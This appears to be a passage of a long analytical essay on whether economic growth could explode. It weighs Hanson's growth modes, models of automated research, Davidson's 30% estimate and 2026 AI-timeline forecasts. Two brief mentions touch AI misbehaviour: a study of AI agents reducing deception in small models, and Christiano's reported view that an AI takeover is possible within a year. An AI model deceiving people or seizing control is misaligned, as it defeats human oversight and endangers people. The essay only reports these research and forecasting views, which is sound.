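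We could infer little about a third jump from two examples, even if all jumps followed the same statistical pattern. Of three independent draws from one distribution, each is equally likely to be the middle one, so the next jump, if there is one, has only a one-in-three chance of falling between the two we know. Hanson wrote in another version of the abstract that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

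The estimate of the timing is weaker still. If industry had added as much growth as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting doublings differently gives 2067 or 2075. When Hanson refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900, the doubling time for industry was nearly the same, at 6.4 years, but the transition to industry came 40 years later than with the full data.

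Growth since 2000 has been slower than Hanson's model predicts. The model has the industrial economy doubling every 6.3 years, which the world economy has never done. Hanson explained this by placing the world in the middle of a slow transition, which is half complete in 2020 on his curve. His formula therefore implies that growth should have kept rising and averaged about 5.4% a year between 2000 and 2019, but it averaged 3.7%. If the industrial economy instead doubles about every 19 years, the shift from farming sped up growth only 48-fold, and a repeat of either past jump would give a doubling time of between one and five months.

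That is closer to the forecast in *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, which predicts a change within a century or so to an economy that doubles every month or faster. The post tests the model on prehistory. If hunting was a single mode, there should have been no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found earlier signs of complex tools and settlements. This is fair evidence against a sudden break at that date, but continuous acceleration would not produce a break either. The post also predicts that the transitions to farming and to industry were about equally smooth, whereas the paper found that the first was sharp and the second gradual.

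A sequence of modes could have its own singular point. If each mode lasted for about the same number of doublings and every jump were about 200-fold, each mode would be about 200 times shorter than the last, as in Panov's law with an α of 200. A mode with a doubling time of two weeks would last about four months, and the next one less than a day. Hanson thinks an endless series is unreasonable and expects physical limits to stop growth within a few decades of the next jump at most. His model therefore supports at most one or two further jumps, and it gives no reason to expect them near 2027.

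### Kurzweil's continued acceleration

Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue without a break of this kind, and he places the Singularity around 2045. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion. In Type I, growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date, while in Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They think Kurzweil means Type I, which fits his denial of any mathematical rupture.

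Kurzweil's dates do not come from the hyperbola. If the rate of turning points doubles every decade, as he held, it will be 16 times as high in 2045 as it was in 2005, whereas Korotayev's formula makes it infinite in 2029. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is about life expectancy. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter about him, he said in 2024 that by 2029 a diligent person would gain a year of life expectancy for every year that passed. The chapter also cites his 2009 prediction, which evidently failed, that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024.

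Kurzweil's rate of progress should have quadrupled between 2005 and 2025, but neither economic growth nor Modis's count of milestones shows a similar increase. This is a bigger problem than one missed date, which does not refute a general law. Anyone who expects acceleration now needs a reason why it should resume.

### The broken loop

Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that draws on a conversation with Paul Christiano, offers such a reason. It starts from Kremer's feedback between people and ideas. Around 1960, the doubling time of the world economy stopped shrinking. By then, richer parents were having fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Machines kept the economy growing, but they couldn't invent things as people could.

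The post overstates how steady the old trend was. It claims that economists in ancient Egypt, Rome and Victorian England would all have predicted a singular point in the early 21st century, but the predicted date has moved by decades or more as researchers changed their data or methods. Its explanation does not depend on that claim and fits the timing well, since the growth rates of population and output both peaked between the 1960s and 1973.

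American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but a steadily growing number of researchers produces only steady growth. Hyperbolic growth requires the number of researchers to grow at an ever faster percentage rate as output rises. Rich countries can add researchers by sending a larger share of people to university, but only until everyone suitable has gone.

AI could restore the link, because money would buy computers that do research. The number of researchers could then grow as fast as the economy could build them. Alexander does not think AI has to be much more intelligent than people for this to work. It does have to replace them, because a tool raises a researcher's output only by a certain amount, while substitutes can be multiplied. In reply to a reader who expected AI to help researchers long before it did research itself, he wrote that if one AI doubles a scientist's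 progress, a second will not triple it.

If the loop were restored, the world would follow a new curve. Its singular point would depend on when machines took over research and how quickly people could build more of them, so the dates in Panov's and Korotayev's fits would be irrelevant.

### When automated research leads to an explosion

Economists usually describe research with the equation

dA/dt = A^φ · L^λ

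Here A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. Existing technology makes new discoveries easier if φ is above zero and harder if φ is below zero. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, L^λ/A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1 and the number of researchers is fixed, this rate falls as A rises. If the number of researchers instead grows at n% a year, the rate settles at λn/(1−φ)% a year.

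Now let AI systems do the research, and let their number grow in proportion to output, which in the simplest case is proportional to A. Then L = cA for some constant c, and

dA/dt = c^λ · A^(φ+λ)

A becomes infinite at a finite date if φ + λ is above 1. When λ = 1, this means φ must be above zero. The next table sets λ to 1, and technology initially grows at 1% a year in each case.

| | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0 | φ = −2.1 |
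|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 59 years | 69 years | 157 years |
| Second doubling | 41 years | 69 years | 670 years |
| Third doubling | 29 years | 69 years | 2,900 years |
| Time to infinity | 200 years | never | never |

The last column uses the American estimate that each 1% improvement in technology makes the next one 3.1% harder, so 1 − φ = 3.1. With that estimate, automating research does not lead to an explosion, even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing. Starting with more AI researchers would shorten every time in the table by the same factor. That could produce decades of rapid progress, but still no explosion.

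Aghion and colleagues analyse a fuller version in which savings pay for the machines that do the research, while people still produce the goods. They reach the same condition, φ above zero. They also consider a case in which machines produce all goods and technology improves at a steady rate. Output is AK, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines. The growth rate rises with A but never becomes infinite, which makes this a Type I explosion.

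Combining the two cases changes the result. Suppose machines do all the research and all the production, but a share m of output goes to the owners of things that nobody can multiply, such as land. Output is then AK^(1−m), and a constant share of it pays for new machines. If research effort is proportional to K, dividing the equation for A by the one for K shows that A eventually grows in proportion to

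K^[(λ+m)/(2−φ)]

Putting this back into the equation for K gives a singular point whenever λ is greater than m(1 − φ). With λ = 1 and 1 − φ = 3.1, there is a singular point if m is below about 0.32.

Kremer's equations have the same threshold. Here machines replace people in the loop, and fixed resources limit them as land limited farmers. Explosive growth is therefore possible even on the pessimistic estimate for ideas, provided machines can also build more machines and land, minerals and energy sites take less than a third of output. As growth put pressure on these resources, their share could rise steeply, which would stop the explosion.

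Automation may not have to be complete. Aghion and colleagues show that when plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, there is a singular point if

b/[(1 − a)(1 − φ)] > 1

where a and b are the automated shares of production and research, and output rises in proportion to A. If the two shares are equal, automating a little over a third of tasks is enough when φ = 0.5, and a little over three quarters when φ = −2.1. Jones has marked a wrong step in the published proof, for which the economist Philip Trammell has supplied a correct version. The result stands, but it depends heavily on how easily tasks can replace one another.

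### Weak links

A fast laboratory computer does not make up for a missing sample. When tasks are hard to replace, the slowest of them hold back the whole, and economists call them weak links. The usual formula adds up a continuum of tasks, each producing Xᵢ:

Y = (∫ Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

The more negative ρ is, the less one task can replace another. Suppose ρ = −1 and machines do 90% of tasks instantly and at no cost. The people they replace move to the remaining tenth, so each of those tasks has ten times as many workers, and output rises a hundredfold. If people could not move, it would rise only tenfold. In either case output then stops rising, and any further growth has to come from the tasks that machines cannot do.

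Weak links can therefore coexist with an enormous rise in output. They prevent an endless acceleration unless the unautomated share shrinks at a rising percentage rate. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth settles at 2% a year. The automated share approaches 100%, but workers still receive about two thirds of all income because the few tasks they still do have become relatively expensive. This may be roughly what happened in the 20th century, when automation was extensive and growth was stable.

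Aghion and colleagues point out that computers became about 10¹¹ times faster between the Second World War and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate. Power stations improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much further they can improve. An AI might also find, as human researchers do, that the easy discoveries have already been made. It could read far more of the existing literature than any person, which would remove one reason research has become harder, but they note that it would not change what there is to discover.

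The comparison with computing is good evidence that one fast-improving input is not enough to cause a jump to faster growth. It is weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly every task, since past computers left most tasks to people. Superintelligence may not be enough either. Aghion and colleagues show that a self-improving AI could become infinitely intelligent in their equations while physical work still limits output, unless the AI also finds ways to speed up that work.

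Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in several connected sectors. Better software, for example, can help other fields, whose progress then helps software. There is also an economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research, which raises output further. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedbacks together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

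Five per cent is a surprisingly low requirement, and it shows how much a small contribution from other sectors can matter when one sector is already close to the threshold. The six-year estimate is less reliable because it assumes those trends continue, and the six years begin only once software research is fully automated. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough. This agrees with the arithmetic of weak links, but how quickly the last tasks will be automated is still the hardest open question.

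The parts of the loop also run at different speeds. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* separates better software, better chip designs and more chip factories, and considers software the least likely to sustain acceleration by itself and chip production the most likely. But software can change in days, while a factory takes years to build, so the feedback most likely to sustain acceleration is also the slowest, at least at first.

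Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for self-improving AI quickly becoming far more intelligent than people rests on growth assumptions without enough support. The table supports his argument to the extent that the outcome depends on φ, which nobody has measured for research done entirely by machines. Because of the same uncertainty, nobody can rule out an explosion.

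Governments could also slow growth by restricting automation, and customers may keep preferring human teachers or nurses. Such resistance would have to be nearly universal to hold back the world economy. A country with 2% of world output that grew at 30% a year would match the output of the rest of the world in about 17 years if the rest grew at 3%.

### What the bottlenecks look like in 2026

AI can now do original research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception, in small AI models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

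Progress on such faults is easy to check, but choosing what to work on is harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. If models keep lagging people in this judgement, more AI researchers would produce many more results without a matching rise in useful ones.

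Something similar has happened in programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. These figures are about what one would expect if writing code took 36% of the time needed for a release and the rest of the work did not speed up. On that assumption, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56%.

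Scientists report the same shift. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that is like adding about a fifth to the research workforce, a useful but one-time gain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing.

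These studies are good evidence that weak links are real, and they should make anyone cautious about inferring economic growth from the abilities of AI models. But they mostly measure people using AI as a tool, and according to Alexander, such use could never have restarted the acceleration. They cannot show what would happen if machines also reviewed the code, ran the experiments and built the laboratories. Early signs would be software releases catching up with the amount of code and backlogs of untested hypotheses beginning to shrink.

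## How do forecasters of the long-run future weigh the argument against other trends?

Economic history supports at least three different forecasts of growth this century, depending on which trend a forecaster extends. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year for 150 years, which suggests similar growth this century. The growth rate of world output has risen over 10,000 years. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, so on that trend it should reach 30% within decades. Birth rates have fallen in most of the world, and if ideas come from people, fewer births should eventually slow growth.

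In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) weighed these forecasts against one another for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how soon AI might transform the world. He asked how likely explosive growth is before 2100, defining it as growth in world output of more than 30% a year.

### How the choice of window drives the answer

In a simplified version of one of Davidson's models, the growth rate stays constant while world output doubles, then changes by a fixed factor after each doubling. The estimate of that factor depends heavily on the period chosen. Davidson found that since 10,000 BCE growth has risen by about 40% on average with each doubling, a factor of 1.4. But since 1950 growth has fallen, from about 5% a year in 1950–1973 to 3.7% in 2000–2019. Output doubled about two and a half times between the midpoints of those two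 periods, so the factor was roughly 0.9 per doubling.

A forecaster who takes both periods seriously can average the two factors. Equal weights give 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.15. In the table, growth starts at 3.5% a year in 2020.

| Weight on the record since 10,000 BCE | Weight on the record since 1950 | Factor per doubling | Growth in 2100 | First year above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.4 | above 30% | 2085 |
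| 50% | 50% | 1.15 | 7% | 2161 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.0 | 3.5% | never |
| 0% | 100% | 0.9 | 2.6% | never |

The rows differ only in their weights, yet their outcomes include an explosion this century, an explosion next century, steady growth and a gradual slowdown. The data don't determine the weights, so forecasters have to judge whether the distant past is still evidence about an economy like today's.

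Davidson's full model draws each factor at random from the historical record, favouring recent ones. On his preferred setting, an observation from 1940 counts 73% as much as one from 2000, and one from 3000 BCE counts 23% as much. The model gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, a 50% chance by 2093, and a 15% chance that it never happens.

The median is fifty years later than the 2043 given by Roodman's model. About forty of those years come from starting at the world's actual growth rate, which is lower than the roughly 7% that Roodman's model predicted for 2019. The other ten come from giving older data less weight. In Davidson's figures, reducing that weight further delays the explosion more.

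| Weight of 1940 | Weight of 3000 BCE | Delay due to discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 49% | 4 years |
| 73% | 23% | 10 years |
| 51% | 4% | 46 years |
| 22% | 0.1% | 190 years |

Davidson rejects the last two rows as unreasonable because they rely overwhelmingly on the last fifty years to forecast a much longer period. An economist could fairly reply that those fifty years are most like the present. Davidson also did not adjust this model for the broken link between output and population, so the 2093 date is best read as a forecast for a world where something restores that link.

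### Steady growth, explosion and ignorance

Davidson calls economists' usual forecast the "standard story". Two of the three methods he found behind it nearly assume their conclusion, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a change of mode is. In the first, some statisticians let growth fluctuate around a constant average, which puts 30% growth more than 25 standard deviations from their central forecast. In the second, other economists model labour, machines and technology but assume that technology improves at a constant rate.

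The third method is to ask experts, who can allow for a break in the trend. In a survey published in 2018, their combined forecast was that output per person would grow by 2.06% a year until 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.12%. Each expert also gave a growth rate that they thought had only a 10% chance of being exceeded, and none of these rates was above 6%. Davidson considers this the most compelling evidence for the standard story, but he points out that the survey gave the experts only twentieth-century growth data and did not mention AI. On average, they rated their own expertise at six out of ten.

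Steady growth has little support in theory. In the research equation dA/dt = A^φ · L^λ, a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth only if φ is exactly 1. If φ is slightly higher, technology becomes infinite at a finite date, and if it is slightly lower, growth fades towards zero. Davidson found that many economic models need a similarly exact value to produce steady growth. He gives about 75% weight to theories without this requirement, in which steady growth comes from a steadily growing number of researchers. Growth in those theories slows when population growth does, so his version of the standard story leans towards stagnation.

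The "explosive growth story" extends Roodman's curve. Davidson trusts it only if AI can replace human workers and so restore the old feedback loop.

In the "ignorance story", nobody understands why growth rose so much in the past, so nobody can rule out another rise. Davidson includes Hanson's growth modes here, because anyone who accepts the past jumps but rules out another has to explain why the jumps should stop. This is a good argument against putting the probability of another rise near zero, but it doesn't help in choosing between, say, 5% and 50%, so Davidson had to get his number from elsewhere.

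### Where his 30% comes from

Davidson's personal estimate is a chain of judgements about AI.

| Judgement | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2080, AI can do any job that a top human worker can do remotely | 45% |
| Such AI would tend to cause explosive growth | 80% |
| No unforeseen bottleneck prevents it | 75% |
| Explosive growth happens even without such AI | 2% |

The first three multiply to 27%. The last applies to the remaining 55% of cases and adds one percentage point. He rounds the total of 28% to 30%. He chose 2080 to leave a couple of decades for growth to build up before 2100.

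He says that on another day his answer might be 15% or 60%, but he defends "more than 10%" more firmly. He also gives about 8% to growth that rises above 5% but never reaches 30%, about 25% to growth between 1.5% and 5%, and about 40% to growth below 1.5%. Slow growth is therefore the most likely outcome in his study, although the study is best known for taking explosive growth seriously. The shorter *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) gives a more cautious estimate, at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy doubles only every fifty years or so.

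The long historical curve directly contributes very little to the 30%, since an explosion without advanced AI accounts for one percentage point. The curve matters more in the second row. Davidson puts about 80% weight on theories in which growth comes from new ideas, partly because they explain the long acceleration. If Garfinkel is right that growth may not have accelerated before the Industrial Revolution, the figure in that row should be somewhat lower, though modern data also support those theories.

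Erdil and Besiroglu later reviewed the same arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) and gave explosive growth about even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Davidson's second and third rows add up to 60% for nearly the same condition.

Davidson shifted his focus from the world economy to the speed of AI research. In 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*, the host introduces his newer model, in which AI is likely, at some point within fifteen years, to improve a thousandfold in a single year. In a later interview with Pethokoukis, *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D*, Davidson, by then at the research organisation Forethought, stressed improvements in software, which need no new chips or factories. Software improvements avoid the slow physical steps that could hold back an economic explosion, but faster progress in software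 is not the same as faster growth in world output.

### A place among other possible futures

Davidson looks only as far as 2100, whereas *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) considers the whole period in which civilisation could exist. It describes four types of trajectory. In a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events do it great harm. In a technological transformation trajectory, radical new technology puts it on a different course, and in an astronomical trajectory it expands beyond the Earth.

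The three changes of mode fit these types fairly well. A slowdown could lead to a long status quo, Panov's crisis could end in catastrophe, and a jump to faster growth would be a technological transformation. Baum and colleagues conclude that the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, especially because of slow astronomical processes. For example, the brightening of the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. A change must therefore come eventually, but this reasoning allows the status quo to last for thousands of centuries first.

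Sandberg's overview of singularity models gives more support to an explosion. It concludes that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, and that growth would probably become extremely fast if minds could be copied. But the date depends on the size of the returns. Suppose the percentage growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power ε, and starts at 3% a year. Output then becomes infinite after 1/(0.03ε) years, which is 67 years if ε is 0.5, 330 years if it is 0.1, and 3,300 years if it is 0.01. The equation therefore reaches a singular point this century only if increasing returns are fairly large.

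In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (2011), Sandberg traces concern about machines outpacing human reasoning back to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas asked in the title of a 2011 paper how many singularities are near. That question is worth asking of any collection of forecasts, because curves for population, output and computing can end at similar dates and still describe different events.

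### Is our time too special to be true?

Some people distrust the argument because it makes our own time so unusual. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought our time was unusual, partly because the world had never changed so fast, and wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that we are probably not.

MacAskill asks whether people now are in a better position to influence the long-run future than people at any other time. This matters to anyone deciding whether to spend money on good causes today or invest it for later. His first reason for doubting this is that if civilisation lasts 10,000 centuries, a century picked at random has one chance in 10,000 of being the most influential, so we would need very strong evidence to believe that ours is the one. His second is that people's ability to shape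 events has grown along with their knowledge. If it continues to grow, later generations will have more influence than we do.

Karnofsky replies, in his *Most Important Century* series on Cold Takes, that our century is already one of the 80 or so fastest-growing there will ever be. If the most influential century has to be one of these, the starting odds that it is ours are about one in 80 instead of one in 10,000. Those odds are much higher but still low, so direct evidence is needed too. The assumption that the most influential century must be among the fastest-growing is also open to doubt. MacAskill accepts that rapid growth makes our time unusual, but he doesn't think this is enough to show that it is the most influential.

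In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous in ways that matter. The starting odds depend on choices with no obvious right answer, such as how long to assume civilisation will last and whether to count centuries or people.

MacAskill's objections also apply less directly to a singular point, which concerns the rate of change rather than anyone's influence over the future. Some generation has to live through the end of a long acceleration. The percentage growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s, and the United Nations does not project a return to anything near that rate. People now in their seventies therefore lived through an event that may never recur. It was unlikely in advance that any given generation would see the peak, but population counts were enough to show that it had happened.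 Suspicion is more useful for lists of turning points, because observers choose which events to include.

### What forecasters rely on in 2026

Economists still base their forecasts mainly on the past century's growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, people at AI companies and policy institutes, the general public, and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists and 38 superforecasters.

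The median forecast in every group was American growth of 2.5% a year. That is higher than the usual official and private forecasts, which are about 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, but ordinary by the standards of the past century. The economists expected modest growth even though, on average, they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Their reasons were historical growth rates, slow adoption of new technology, an ageing population, policy responses and possible shortages of infrastructure.

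The survey also asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In this scenario, robots could help in any home or factory, and automated researchers could finish years of work in days or months. The economists still forecast that growth would be only 3.5% by 2050, and the experts as a whole forecast around 4%. Davidson, on a similar assumption, gave a 60% chance of at least 30% growth. The economists' answers were much more spread out for this scenario than for their ordinary forecasts, so their central forecast is compatible with some chance of explosive growth, though it is still far from Davidson's view.

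Karger and colleagues found that differences over the economic effects of very capable AI explained more of the spread in long-run forecasts than differences over how soon it will arrive. Fisher and Severini (2025) examine the written debate in *Making AI Inevitable* and hold that prominent disputes about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change more than disagreements about the technology. The economists' reasons support this view, since someone who expects AI to spread like electricity is extending a different stretch of history from someone who expects it to restart the old feedback between ideas and people.

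Forecasters of AI have moved to direct measurements. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published three updates in 2026, each with newer measurements.

- AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. One author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for AI that replaces human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.
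- Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. Their dates became only slightly earlier.
- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relied most on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

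In the November update, all the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define AI as having reached this level when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These forecasts also extrapolate, but from far shorter periods than Roodman's, and they use no data on world population, gross world product or the turning points of life. A straight line through recent gains in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, while an exponential curve through the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues warn that such self-reports may be too optimistic. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

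Their record over the year is a reason to be cautious about the exact dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the figure to 75%. By November they judged the acceleration caused by AI to be five months ahead of the scenario. These are different measures, so both findings can be true, but the forecast depends on which measure the forecaster trusts. In August, even their most aggressive model assigned less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they inferred from METR's report three months later.

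Other forecasters have also changed their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who once defended continuous acceleration against Garfinkel, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics.

The next table sets the main forecasts beside the evidence behind them.

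| Forecast | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, median forecast | American growth of 2.5% a year | Past growth, slow adoption, ageing |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid AI progress | About 4% a year by 2050 | Judgement about AI's economic effects |
| Davidson | About 30% chance of explosive growth by 2100 | Growth theory and forecasts of AI |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About 50% by 2100 if AI can replace workers | Growth theory |
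| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Measured speed of AI research |

The first and last rows could both be right, because AI could take over research years before it changes the growth of a whole economy. If the last row is right, the first step in Davidson's chain most needs revising. He gave a 45% chance that AI would be able to do any remote job by 2080, and AI that beats experts at virtually all tasks could do so. Raising that figure to 90% without changing his other judgements would raise his probability of explosive growth to about 54%. The remaining doubt would be almost entirely about economics, and the economists in the survey also disagree with him about that.
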